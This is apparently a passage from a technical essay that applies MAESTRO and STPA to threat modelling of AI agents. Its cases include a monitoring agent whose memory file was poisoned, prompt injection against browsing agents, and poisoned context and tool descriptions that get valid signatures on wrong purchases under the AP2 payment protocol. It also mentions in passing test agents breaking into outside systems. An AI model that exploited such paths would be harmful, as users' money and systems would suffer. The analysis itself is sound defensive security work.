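Leveson and Thomas describe a real case of this kind, involving the lithium-ion batteries of an airliner in 2013. The designers had planned that if a battery malfunctioned, the environmental control system would open and close valves to carry smoke away from the cabin. But the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered that system, so the valves could not move. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in ten million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Leveson and Thomas's own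 diagram would have revealed the power problem only if someone had drawn the power supply. Their procedure leaves such details for the fourth step, when the analyst works out how each command and piece of feedback physically travels.

MAESTRO's inventory for layer 4 includes messaging systems, so an analyst using it would at least list the broker. The checklist for that layer is mostly about intruders, with entries for excessive permissions, exposed credentials and denial-of-service attacks, and these don't cover a full disk. An STPA user can borrow the inventory, write next to every box and arrow the machines, networks and accounts it depends on, and look for names that appear more than once. For the expense agent, the broker would appear next to the duplicate check, the morning report and the suspend command.

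## A network-monitoring agent with a poisoned memory

The expense agent is hypothetical, but Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) built a working agent that monitors a computer network. In *Securing Agentic AI*, they analysed it with MAESTRO's seven layers and then attacked it in two ways. The second attack put false records into the agent's memory. Their account is detailed enough to trace those records from an edited file to a slower alarm, and to check which steps appear on each kind of diagram.

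### The prototype and its risk scores

The agent measures latency (the delay before data arrives) and other signs of a network's health. When it detects an anomaly, it records the passing traffic to a file, searches the file for signs of an attack, and has a language model interpret the results. The findings go to a dashboard, where an administrator can accept or override the agent's decisions. A tuning module sets the length of each recording using history.json, where the agent keeps its past alerts.

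Zambare and colleagues put the language model in layer 1, the pipelines that collect and filter measurements in layer 2, and the planning logic that calls the other modules in layer 3. Layers 4 to 7 follow MAESTRO's usual scheme, with logs and dashboards in layer 5. Neither the tuning module nor history.json appears by name in this mapping. An analyst could reasonably put the file in layer 2 as data or layer 5 as a log.

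The paper then lists ten threats and rates each for likelihood (P), impact (I) and exploitability (E), from 1 for low to 3 for high. The risk score is the product, R = P × I × E, so the maximum is 27. Resource exhaustion scores 27, three threats score 18, and four score 12. Goal manipulation and knowledge base poisoning have the lowest score, 9.

The memory attack is a form of knowledge base poisoning, which the paper scored 3 × 3 × 1, with the 1 reflecting low exploitability. But the paper also reports carrying out the attack and calls it low-effort and high-impact. An exploitability rating of 3 would have tripled the score and tied it with resource exhaustion for the highest.

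The layer assignments are also inconsistent. Four of the ten threats have one primary layer in the paper's table of layers and another in its table of risk scores. One of them, memory and context manipulation, moves from layer 1 to layer 3. The attack could equally well have been classified under this threat, which has a score of 12.

### Two attacks on one machine

The first test used recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with requests. The traffic was replayed five times at 10,000 packets a second. The dashboard normally updated every seven or eight seconds, but under attack the interval grew to more than 13 seconds, and the machine ran short of processing power and memory.

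For the second, they manually added 20 false records of severe attacks to history.json. The tuning module set a moderate recording time, such as 34 seconds, when it had genuine records or none, but a longer one when it had the false records. The longer recording produced a very large file, slowed detection, and increased the load on the processor and memory.

This second test shows that an edited file can change the agent's behaviour, but the paper does not report how much longer the recording became, how much larger the file grew or how long the delay lasted. It also does not report how many times the authors repeated the test.

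Both tests ran on a single machine. The authors also acknowledge that some of the agent's decisions follow simple preset rules, and the tuning module may work this way. *NetMoniAI* (Zambare, Thanikella and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from the same group, in which the component that sets recording times is part of the data collection software and separate from the language model. If the prototype has the same design, the false records misled an ordinary program. The result would then have little bearing on language models, but it would apply to any software that adjusts itself based on an unprotected log.

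### From the edited file to the slow alarm

Zambare and colleagues assign the attack to layers 2 and 3 in their summary of the test. The table compares those two labels with what happened.

| Step | What happened | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The authors added 20 false records to history.json | Layer 2 |
| 2 | The tuning module read the file to set a recording time | Layer 3, but not when it read the file |
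| 3 | The module inferred that the network was under heavy attack | Nothing |
| 4 | The module set a longer recording time | Layer 3, but not the command |
| 5 | The recording grew, analysis slowed and the load on the machine rose | Nothing |

An engineer with only the labels would know roughly where to look, but not that false alerts lead to long recordings. The authors had to explain that in prose, where they also say that the poisoning led to resource exhaustion, which they assign to layers 4 and 5. None of their layer tables lists either layer for knowledge base poisoning, so the only harm the test produced falls outside the layers listed for the attack.

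In NetMoniAI, recording starts when a measurement crosses a threshold. If the prototype works the same way, the false records have no effect until the next anomaly, which could come days after the intruder has left. An investigator who examined only the logs from the day of the slow alarm would then miss the edit.

The agent did not miss an attack in this test. The paper's list of threats includes a case in which someone alters the alert history and the agent then overlooks a repeat attack, but the test added attacks that had never happened and did not hide real ones.

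### The same case as a control loop

Zambare and colleagues did not use STPA, so the following loop is an original analysis of their case.

| Part of the loop | In normal use | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Past alerts in history.json | Includes 20 severe attacks that never happened |
| Process model of the tuning module | The network's recent level of danger | Severe attacks are frequent |
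| Control action | Record for about 34 seconds | Record for much longer |
| Controlled process | Traffic recording and the analysis that follows | A huge file and slow detection |

The hazard is that an attack is in progress and the administrator has not heard about it. The unsafe control action (UCA) is that the tuning module makes the recording too long when the network has had no recent severe attacks. The *STPA Handbook* classifies this as a command applied for too long if recording is one continuous action, or as a "stop" given too late if starting and stopping are separate commands, but the analyst finds the same problem either way.

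The agent analyses the traffic only after the recording ends, so a longer recording delays the analysis, even if it seems like a sensible precaution. Suppose that the poisoned recording lasts 300 seconds and a real attack begins ten seconds into it. The agent starts its analysis 290 seconds after the attack begins, instead of 24, and has about nine times as much traffic to search if the traffic is steady. The usual performance figures might not include this delay. In one run of NetMoniAI, the recording took 25 seconds, yet the paper reports that the whole process finished within five seconds of the anomaly. That figure presumably leaves out the recording, which the poisoning lengthens.

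Drawing the loop also reveals a gap unrelated to the attacker. The tuning module sets the recording time, but the paper describes no signal to the module when the files have become too large to analyse promptly. With such a signal, the module could have shortened the next recording even while still relying on the false alerts. The paper proposes controls that respond to load as future work.

The other types of UCA lead to a case that the paper's tests did not cover, in which a recording stops too soon, before an attack becomes visible. An intruder could cause this by deleting genuine alerts. The handbook warns about controllers that assume a default value when feedback is missing, and the tuning module similarly picks a moderate time when it has no records. That time is harmless on a quiet network but could be too short on one that attackers target every night.

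*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) lists four things that any controller needs: a goal, a means of acting, a way to observe the process, and a model of it. An adversary could target any of them. The false records corrupted the tuning module's model through what it could observe, but left its goal and means of acting intact. The flood of traffic affected a different controller, the administrator, whose dashboard fell behind. Such delays can also occur without an attacker.

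### Memory that the agent writes itself

An attacker would need access to the machine to edit history.json, and with that access could probably change the tuning module too. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier research on memory poisoning, which often assumed the attacker could reach the memory store directly or use the agent with a victim's credentials. A more realistic attacker plants false content in something the agent reads, and the agent saves it during its normal work.

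*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes the process with two equations. The memory after session t is M<sub>t</sub> = U(M<sub>t−1</sub>, τ<sub>t</sub>), where τ<sub>t</sub> is the record of that session and U is the software's method of updating the memory. At the start of each session, the agent retrieves c<sub>t</sub> = ρ(M<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>), where x<sub>t</sub> is the user's request and ρ is the retrieval method. An attacker who alters one observation changes τ<sub>t</sub>, which can change the memory and everything the agent later retrieves from it.

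Memory is therefore a feedback path from one session to the next, and poisoning it corrupts the feedback. The resulting error can last longer than one from a faulty sensor. The next correct reading replaces a false wheel speed, but a false record can return whenever the agent consults its memory, and the agent may base new records on it.

An attack of this kind works only if the agent stores the false content, retrieves it later and acts on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures these stages separately. Zambare and colleagues skipped the first stage by editing the file themselves, so their test provides evidence only about the other two.

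An outsider might manage the first stage without touching the machine, for example by launching 20 noisy but harmless attacks, each of which the agent might log as severe. The records would be accurate, but the tuning module would still overestimate the danger. There is some evidence that outsiders can mislead such agents through the data they monitor. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that researchers used crafted requests to plant misleading measurements, and agents managing computer clusters then compromised their own systems. A filter that accounted for the data's structure blocked these attacks without harming normal performance.

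*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests checking whether a single source accounts for a disproportionate share of the results an agent learns from. Twenty severe alerts from one address would fail that check. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents which write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning.

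### Which part to repair

Zambare and colleagues value the seven layers because an operator can use them to locate a weakness and often repair it quickly within one layer. Their own case supports this. For layer 2, they recommend isolating the agent's memory and controlling access to it. The team in charge of the data could do that without knowing anything about recording times, and if it kept intruders from writing to history.json, it would have stopped the attack the researchers tried. An operator working from the control loop might instead set a maximum recording time. That would have limited the delay, but the false records could still mislead any other module that read the file.

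The harmless attacks are harder to repair in layer 2, because the agent writes those records itself, with full permission. A maximum recording time would still limit the delay. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, advises analysts to look beyond the feedback path when the feedback is at fault. For the Mars Polar Lander, Thomas suggests adding a second source of information, such as the radar altimeter, or having the software ignore very brief touchdown signals. The monitoring agent could similarly compare its alerts with the saved recordings, or start analysing the traffic before the recording finishes.

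Huang (2026), who created MAESTRO, defends its layers as a guide to spending. *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents* uses them to compare two groups of incidents in which agents under test broke into outside systems. Huang concludes that one group was mainly a failure of configuration and operations, while the other came from a model's pursuit of its goal, so a company that confused them would pay for the wrong repair. But both groups involved all seven layers, and Huang tells readers to rely on the table's descriptions rather than the layer names. The diagnosis depended on how the parts interacted, and Huang concedes that looking at a single layer understates both cases.

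The monitoring agent presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Both attacks slow the system and raise processor load, so an operator who saw only those symptoms would probably start with the servers in layer 4. Limiting incoming traffic might help against the flood but would leave the false records in place, and a faster server would make the poisoning harder to notice.

The recording time is a better clue. In the agent's log from the flood test, one recording lasts 32 seconds, close to the normal 34, whereas the false records led to longer recordings. An operator who logged each recording time and the alerts behind it could tell the two attacks apart and give the repair to the right team. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a similar benefit from splitting fault diagnosis into four logged stages. Engineers could identify the stage that failed, correct it and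 rerun the process from there.

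## A payment protocol with threats assigned to layers

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analysed version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025 so that agents could buy things on a user's behalf. They labelled the threats by MAESTRO layer and by phase of the transaction. They also stated rules for choosing the layer labels, unlike Zambare and colleagues, whose labels were inconsistent.

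### Mandates and phases

A mandate is a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which releases the means of payment. If anyone alters a mandate after signing, the signature no longer matches.

A user who stays for the whole purchase approves the final cart and signs "closed" mandates for it. A user who wants to leave earlier signs "open" mandates, which contain limits such as a maximum price. The agent later finds a suitable cart and signs the closed mandates with its own key. In both cases the user signs on a trusted surface, a screen that must run on ordinary software with no language model.

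AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the signed limits to contain the damage. But the signature does not protect the catalogue entries, messages and tool results that the agent uses to draft the mandate. Aviv and colleagues point out that an attacker who influences these inputs can get a valid signature on the wrong purchase.

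They divide a transaction into five phases:

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| P1. Preparation | The parties set up keys, credentials and addresses |
| P2. Context formation | The agent assembles a cart and the merchant signs it |
| P3. Authorisation | The user or the agent signs the mandates |
| P4. Verification and use | The merchant and the payment companies check the mandates and take the money |
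| P5. Retention | The parties keep mandates and receipts for audits and disputes |

The phases run in this order when the user is present. When the user leaves early, part of P3 comes before P2, because the user signs the open mandates before there is a cart. The agent then builds the cart and signs the closed mandates, which completes P3.

### What they found and tested

Aviv and colleagues describe a threat by its actor, surface, capability and goal. For example, a merchant (the actor) writes its own listings (the capability), so it can put misleading terms in a product catalogue (the surface) to get a signature on something the user did not intend (the goal). The model has four actors, eleven surfaces, eighteen capabilities and six goals. They also record which of five deployment designs each threat applies to. In one design, the shopping agent and the merchant's agent share a tool server,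 so whoever compromises that server can mislead both sides of a sale.

The result is a catalogue of 48 threats. Each threat's score starts as the average of a standard severity score for software flaws and the sum of ten factors specific to agents, such as tool use and memory, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. That average is multiplied by 0.97 because the evidence comes from demonstrations and not from real attacks. Poisoned context before signing, for instance, scores (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2. Eight threats score 7.0 or higher, which puts them in the High band or above, in at least one design.

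Five demonstrations covered all eight, using a deployment of AP2 built for the paper because no complete public one existed. In one, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. Someone has loosened the instructions of the sub-agent that compares proposed mandates with the user's request. The merchant's terms say that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of headroom, so the shopping agent drafts a mandate with an $80 ceiling. The sub-agent raises no objection, the user approves, and the merchant charges $80 with every signature valid. The demonstrations show that such attacks can work when a deployment has particular weaknesses, but not how many deployments will have them.

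The paper also compares its catalogue with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to apply the STRIDE checklist. The tool produced 124 threat scenarios, all of which matched something in the catalogue, while 16 of the catalogue's 48 threats had no match. This is a good result for the catalogue, but it doesn't show how much the layers contributed, because the paper compared the researchers' finished work with a single automated run for each design.

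Eight independent raters then scored a sample of 25 threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the original severity band. The raters did not assign layers, so the study provides no evidence on whether a second analyst would choose the same ones.

### Two threats and the rules for their layers

The paper has two main rules for assigning threats to layers. A threat belongs in layer 1, foundation models, only if it depends on the model's behaviour. A change to tool metadata, such as the description an agent reads when deciding whether to use a tool, belongs in layer 7, 3 or 2, depending on which object it affects.

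The camera merchant used **poisoned context (T-1)** to raise the ceiling. The text can arrive in a catalogue, a message from another agent, a document store or a tool result. Without a rule, an analyst could file those routes under data operations, the agent ecosystem and perhaps agent frameworks. The paper puts T-1 in layer 1 because the attack exploits the model's response to the text. This settles where to file the attack and keeps one weakness from being listed three or four times.

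**Poisoned tool descriptions (T-2)** go in layer 7 because the attacker changes tool metadata. But the attack also depends on the model reading the description and following the instruction hidden in it, and the paper says that models give such descriptions high weight as instructions. T-2 therefore also meets the condition for layer 1, and the paper doesn't say which rule takes priority. The words "only when" in the layer 1 rule exclude threats that have nothing to do with the model, but they don't require every threat that depends on the model to go there.

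The choice among layers 7, 3 and 2 also takes judgement. A tool description might be at once an entry in a public registry, a setting in the agent's toolkit and a row in a database. In another of the High threats, a tool with a look-alike name receives requests meant for the genuine one. The paper assigns this threat to layer 3, but a tool's name is also metadata, so an analyst could reasonably argue for layer 7.

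The paper does have a tie-breaker for a different classification, which sorts the 48 threats into five families according to what the attack corrupts, such as signing authority or transaction state. A threat that corrupts several things is classified by the one where the protocol's guarantees first break. T-1 and T-2 are in the same family and sub-family because both lead the agent to write the attacker's intent into the mandate. A similar tie-breaker for layers would make the layer labels easier to reproduce.

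Other analysts who use MAESTRO have made different choices. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) puts tampering with prompt templates in layer 3, whereas the loosened instructions in the camera case, a similar threat, are in layer 1. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the messaging protocol that AP2 deployments often use, and assigns some threats to two layers. It puts a forged agent card, the file in which an agent advertises its abilities and address, in layers 3 and 4, and a replayed task in layers 3 and 2. MAESTRO's creator co-wrote this paper, so the framework is presumably meant to allow double labels. But a company that received reports from two of these teams could not compare the number of threats in each layer.

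### Prompt injection at nearly every step

Browsing agents operate websites for a user, clicking links and filling in forms. Mudryi and colleagues mapped their parts to MAESTRO's layers and found that the agents accept untrusted text "at nearly every step", which makes prompt injection the most pervasive attack in practice. They trace one malicious string through the stack. It enters from a web page (layer 2) or the wider ecosystem (layer 7) and overrides the constraints on the model (layer 1). The agent framework then issues harmful tool calls (layer 3), which run in a browser on the company's servers (layer 4). The attack can falsify or flood the logs (layer 5) and expose passwords (layer 6), and the agent may pass false information to other agents, which brings the attack back to layer 7.

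Their appendix nevertheless lists prompt injection under layer 1. An analyst could defend at least four other labels, depending on what the label is supposed to record:

| What the label might record | Layer for the browsing agent |
|---|---|
| Where the text enters | 2 or 7 |
| Where it changes the agent's behaviour | 1 |
| Where the harmful command runs | 4 |
| Where the loss of passwords appears | 6 |
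| Where engineers can block it | 3, among others |

The last row matters most to a team with a limited budget, and the label "layer 1" could lead them to fix the wrong component. Mudryi and colleagues tested Browser Use, a popular open-source agent, and showed that text planted on a web page could make it reveal login details. The software put the page's content at the end of the prompt, where models tend to give text more weight, and didn't warn the model about untrusted text. Both faults are in the code that assembles the prompt. A stronger remedy they discuss also changes the agent rather than the model. It separates the part that plans from the part that handles untrusted content, and it reduced successful injections to zero in benchmarks.

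The AP2 study's test results bear on the same point. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner with three parts: one reads source code and settings, one compares the assumptions in the different parties' software, and one simulates attacks. In the design with a shared tool server, the first two parts detected T-1 in all five runs, but the third never did, possibly because it only simulates threats for which it has a prepared attack. Still, engineers could find this "foundation model" threat by reading code. In the design with several sub-agents, all three parts missed it.

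When one cause affects most layers, labeling it with a single layer is useful mainly for filing. Listing all the affected layers is not much better. Aviv and colleagues tag the shopping agent, as a surface, with six of the seven layers, which rules out only the evaluation and observability layer. Mudryi and colleagues describe the attack's path in prose, which is more useful because it shows each place where someone could interrupt the attack.

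### From user to merchant as a control structure

Neither study uses STPA. The following control structure is an original sketch based on AP2's documents, for a user who leaves before the purchase.

| Controller | Commands going down | Feedback coming up |
|---|---|---|
| User | Sign an open mandate; withdraw it | The mandate's terms on the trusted surface; the agent's reports |
| Shopping agent | Sign a closed mandate; request payment; submit the order | The merchant's signed cart; receipts |
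| Credential provider | Release or refuse the means of payment | The payment mandates; risk data; the payment receipt |
| Merchant | Complete or refuse the order | The checkout mandates; the result of the payment |

The top row has the weakest feedback. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has receipts sent to the shopping agent, the credential provider and sometimes the card network, but does not list the user as a recipient. Unless the wallet or bank sends its own alert, the user learns about the purchase from the agent, which the protocol treats as a potential attacker.

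The agent has a stricter rule: after presenting an open mandate, it must not present another until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous one. This rule prevents duplicate purchases and handles silence more safely than the expense agent did with its late duplicate check. But if the network loses the rejection, the agent keeps waiting and the concert sells out. An STPA user would record this as a missing command.

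Suppose the user has signed an open mandate for $30 of coffee a month for a year. On 1 June at 9.00 the agent selects the mandate and starts to build the cart. At 9.01 the user withdraws the mandate in the agent's app, which removes it from the list of active mandates, but the task in progress has its own copy. At 9.02 the agent signs the closed mandates and requests payment. The UCA is that the shopping agent signs a closed mandate after the user has withdrawn the open one, although the same command would have been correct before the withdrawal.

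AP2's checks would not stop this payment. The merchant and the credential provider verify the signatures, the links between the mandates, and limits such as the amount and number of payments, all of which are in order here. Under AP2, a shopping agent should offer a way to manage active mandates, but the verification rules include no step to check whether the user has withdrawn one. Managing mandates on outside trusted surfaces, such as a separate wallet, is beyond AP2's scope.

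Expiry dates help only with short tasks. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish, and its sample mandates last one hour. But it also supports monthly payments, and a mandate for twelve of them must stay valid for about eleven months. Work on AP2's core specification continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body. Its chief technology officer, Kaushik, notes that today's payment infrastructure offers limited support for persistent, machine-readable consent.

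### Whether the phases capture the withdrawal

Phase labels add information that the layers lack. Two of the eight High threats, the sub-agent's loosened instructions and the poisoned context, are in layer 1. The first acts in P1, before any purchase begins, and the second in P2 and P3, so different teams would have to look for them at different times. The catalogue also contains several threats that an STPA user would call problems of timing or order. In one, the agent calls a tool before the user has consented. In another, someone changes the cart between the user's review and the signature.

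The 48 threats do not include a withdrawn mandate. The phases do show where the payment takes place, since the agent signs in P3 and the other parties check in P4. Aviv and colleagues list what those parties must verify in P4, including the expiry date and whether anyone has already used the mandate, but not whether the user still wants the purchase. The closest threats involve reused or expired mandates, but in the coffee example the mandate has not expired and June's payment is the first one that month.

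The phases cover the parties' preparation, signing, use and storage of a mandate, but not its withdrawal. Withdrawal can happen at any time after the user signs, and P3 and P4 look the same whether or not it has happened. An analyst could add "withdrawn" as a possible state and ask what the software would do in each phase. This would amount to writing the context of an unsafe control action, with the phases as a checklist of moments to consider.

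A layer and a phase together do not identify a single problem. Two threats rated High share the label "layer 6, P4". In one, a fraudster's shopping agent supplies false risk data, and the credential provider relies on it when deciding whether to ask for extra proof of identity. In the other, a payments platform fails to keep its merchants' data apart, so one merchant can obtain payment credentials belonging to another's customer. The first threat calls for risk data signed by a trusted source, and the second calls for a record of which merchant each credential belongs to. Aviv and colleagues rejected phases as a basis for their five families because a phase records when an attack happens but not how it works.

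The control structure suggests that, to repair the coffee payment, the withdrawal of the mandate has to reach a party that can refuse the payment whatever the agent does. The credential provider already tracks earlier payments to enforce a budget. Deleting the mandate from the agent's list is not enough, particularly if several sub-agents have copies. The paper rates replay of a mandate as more severe with several sub-agents (6.7) than with a single agent (6.3), because the sub-agents can use the mandate at the same time.

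AP2 lets implementers define new constraints, and one of these could require the provider to confirm with the user's wallet that the mandate is still active. The provider would need to check immediately before releasing the means of payment, since a check at 9.00 would have missed the withdrawal at 9.01. AP2 requires a provider to treat any constraint its software does not recognise as failed, so some users would miss a coffee delivery they wanted until their provider updated its software.

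## The 2026 revision of MAESTRO

The studies of the expense agent, the network monitor and AP2 all used the 2025 version of MAESTRO, which has seven layers. On 22 June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance released a ten-layer version for open peer review, along with papers on how companies should govern their agents. A central idea in these papers is the "control plane", which covers only part of what STPA calls a control structure, despite the similar name.

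### Ten layers in three domains

The Cloud Security Alliance revised MAESTRO because of what it calls Agency Risk. *MAESTRO v2* (2026) compares a compromised agent to a hostile insider who has legitimate credentials and works at machine speed. The new layers follow a reference architecture, a standard diagram of an agent system, from the Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026). The Alliance's public summaries name three groups of layers, called domains, but not the ten layers themselves, so the last column of this table is a guess from the names.

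| Layers | Domain | Where the 2025 layers probably went |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Governance and accountability | Evaluation and observability (5); security and compliance (6) |
| 4–7 | Agency, environment and execution | Agent frameworks (3); agent ecosystem (7) |
| 1–3 | Infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge | Foundation models (1); data operations (2); deployment and infrastructure (4) |

If this is right, old and new labels are easy to confuse. A compromised container image was a layer 4 threat in 2025, but the new layer 4 is in the domain where agents act. Aviv and colleagues would have to relabel many of their 48 payment threats. On 5 June, shortly before the release, even MAESTRO's creator was still tagging threats with the old seven layers in *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework* (Huang, 2026).

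Version 2 also has "horizontal cross-cutting layers" for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management. The summary does not make clear whether these are layers 8 to 10 or an addition to the ten. Either way, an analyst now has a reason to consider monitoring at every layer. That could have helped with the expense agent, whose manager had no feedback about the document store that held the invented receipt rule.

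### The control plane and the four levels of autonomy

In cloud computing, a control plane is the part of a system that administrators use to configure and direct the part that does the work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) uses the term for everything through which an "Agent Owner" directs, monitors and governs agents. These controls are spread across all ten layers, so no single product or layer is the control plane. In an article also called *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*, Reavis (2026) describes visibility as one of the most immediate problems, because companies often know little about what their agents do once they are running.

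At least one working design already uses MAESTRO to map threats. *AAGATE* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a control plane built on Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the control plane continuously collects measurements and scores them with an OWASP severity scale.

The Agentic Trust Framework sets the rules for how much freedom an agent gets, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) adopts it as the control plane's operating model. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) starts from zero trust, the principle that no user or system gets access by default and each must keep proving that it should have access. A company must answer five questions about every agent, from "Who are you?" to "What if you go rogue?". The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every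 RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* explains that the wording is deliberately plain so that board members can understand the results.

An agent earns autonomy by moving up through four levels:

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Minimum before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intern | Read data and report | Oversee it continuously | 2 weeks |
| 2. Junior | Recommend actions, and carry them out once approved | Approve every action | 4 weeks, with more than 95% of recommendations accepted |
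| 3. Senior | Act within set limits and notify people | Read the notifications and intervene if necessary | 8 weeks without a critical incident |
| 4. Principal | Act autonomously within its domain | Set strategy and handle unusual cases | None, but any significant incident triggers automatic demotion |

Each promotion also depends on security checks, evidence of business value, a clean incident record and approval from named roles, such as the agent's technical owner. An agent needs at least 14 weeks to move from first deployment to Principal.

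The expense agent would be a Senior, since the Alliance's examples for that level include automated refunds within limits. It would first have to spend at least four weeks as a Junior, with a person approving every claim. The company receives 200 claims a day and its reviewer can check 40, so it would need five reviewers. If it kept only the one it has, that reviewer might read 40 claims and approve the other 160 unread. If the agent were wrong about 20 of the 200 and the errors were evenly spread, the reviewer would catch four. The acceptance rate would be 98%, and the agent would qualify for promotion. Five careful reviewers would have caught all 20 errors, which would have lowered the acceptance rate to 90% and kept the agent a Junior.

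The Alliance lists approval fatigue as a main risk for Junior agents, but approval fatigue also raises the approval rate that promotion depends on. The table of promotion requirements calls the 95% threshold "accuracy". Accuracy is a better measure, but someone has to check the recommendations against the right answers. The Alliance's one case study, of a healthcare IT team, reports that people approved more than 95% of an agent's recommendations without changes, but not how many of those were correct.

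The order of the security checks is also questionable. Adversarial testing is required only before promotion to Principal, although a Senior agent can already use credentials and act without approval. Penetration testing comes one level earlier, but it checks whether testers can break in, and a fraudster can hide an instruction in a receipt without breaking in.

### Whether the control plane is a control structure

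The Alliance's documents supply some of what an STPA analysis needs, but not all of it.

| What STPA needs | What the control plane and trust framework provide |
|---|---|
| Controllers | The Agent Owner, and the people who approve actions and promotions |
| Commands | Approve, promote, demote, terminate, revoke sessions, roll back |
| Feedback | Logs, alerts about unusual behaviour, notifications of a Senior agent's actions |
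| Conditions that make a command unsafe | Requirements for promotion and a trigger for demotion, but nothing comparable for termination or rollback |

The Alliance says that the full paper on the control plane also sets out its functions and capabilities, so the paper may name more commands than these. But the definition treats the agent only as something its owner controls, whereas in an STPA control structure the manager controls the expense agent and the agent also controls the payments. The definition mainly covers commands like the finance manager's, which accounted for eight of the expense system's sixteen UCAs.

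For the other half, which were the agent's own, the trust framework provides lists of permitted actions, rate limits and caps on each transaction. These limits are useful, but they don't change with the circumstances, so a cap that allows a $60 taxi fare also allows the agent to pay the same fare again.

A safeguard can itself cause a UCA when nobody specifies its context. For a company's first agents, the Alliance recommends "retry with backoff", which means repeating a failed call after increasingly long waits. This is sensible for a timetable search, but it would make the travel agent pay twice, because its first payment went through and only the confirmation was lost.

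The framework's kill switch has to stop an agent in less than a second, but that speed is little use to a manager who hears about payments only once a day. Real-time notifications for Senior agents would help, but with 170 payments in an eight-hour day, the manager would get one about every three minutes and would soon stop reading them.

Automatic demotion can itself be unsafe. The Alliance gives responding to security incidents as an example of work for a Principal agent. Suppose such an agent is shutting an intruder out of the company's servers at night and mistakenly disconnects the payroll system. If that counts as a significant incident and the agent drops to Junior, it needs a person's approval for its next step while everyone is asleep. An intruder who knew the rule might provoke the mistake deliberately. An STPA user would find this case by asking when demoting an agent would be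 harmful, and might then require somebody to take over before the demotion takes effect.

Huang's ORCHIDEAS, a design method for agents, comes closer to specifying context. Software checks every action against a written policy and allows it, sends it to one or more people for approval, or refuses it. When a user starts a task, the system also issues an "intent token", which records the goal, the data the agent may use, a budget and an expiry time. A token with a budget of one payment would stop the travel agent from paying again. It might not stop the expense agent, because the employee's phone submitted the receipt twice and the system could issue a valid token for each submission.

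A decision point can also check only the actions that reach it. If the agent fails to pay a valid claim, or the manager fails to suspend the agent, there is no action to refuse. The decision point therefore can't catch the first of STPA's four types of UCA, a needed command that is never given. An approval queue may also add cases of the third type, a command given at the wrong time, by delaying a correct command.

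The Alliance's summary of MAESTRO v2 describes a "centralized Trust Control Plane", but elsewhere the Alliance says that the controls are distributed across ten layers. The two descriptions are compatible, since a company could set rules centrally and enforce them locally. But the documents leave open whether a single service handles identity, monitoring and the kill switch. If one does, a single outage could disable all three, as the full disk disabled the expense system's message broker.

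### A scanner that follows data between layers

*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) addresses more directly the connections missing from a stack diagram. It adds MAESTRO to TITO (Threat In and Threat Out), an open-source program that reads an agent's code without running it. TITO looks for features such as model calls, tool lists and memory, and assigns them to layers. For each finding, it traces the inputs that could lead to the behaviour and the actions that could follow. Leath and Huang describe this as treating the layers "not as labels, but as execution context".

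They demonstrated it on an assistant that could run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system), read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds TITO found 24 assets, such as databases and passwords, with 169 data flows between them, and identified nine threats. The most severe was an exposed key for the model provider's service, which ordinary scanners also catch. The more interesting result was a chain:

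1. The user's message goes into the model's input without any checks.
2. The model's output goes straight to the code that calls the tools, which does not check permissions.
3. The tools can run commands, change files and send data outside the company.
4. The agent stores the conversation in long-term memory, so an instruction planted once can return in later sessions.

The fourth step closes the loop by leading back to the model's input. An ordinary scanner would flag the line of code that runs a shell command but not show that an outsider's message could determine which command it runs. Engineers could easily turn TITO's finding into a UCA, namely that the agent runs a shell command when the instruction came from someone with no authority to give it. They could then fix it by putting a permission check between the model and the tools.

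Tracing automatically adds many of the flows that a stack diagram lacks. It would probably have found that the expense agent was saving notes in the policy store. But TITO checks whether data is validated as it moves between components, which was not the problem with the late duplicate check. The code contained the 30-second timeout but not the 90-second wait at the end of the month. A scanner could have a rule for this case, such as flagging any code that turns a timeout into an empty result, but Leath and Huang do not describe one.

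A missing flow is harder to find than an unchecked one, because TITO can trace a path only if the code contains it. Some of the worst flaws in the earlier cases were paths that nobody had built. The network monitor's tuning module, for instance, apparently received no signal when its recordings became too large. The expense reviewer's backlog and the manager's morning routine would not be in the agent's code either. Leath and Huang acknowledge that TITO covers only layers 1 to 3 in depth, and that the other layers will require information about servers, monitoring and the running system. Those layers include layer 5, where the playbook places the human reviewer.

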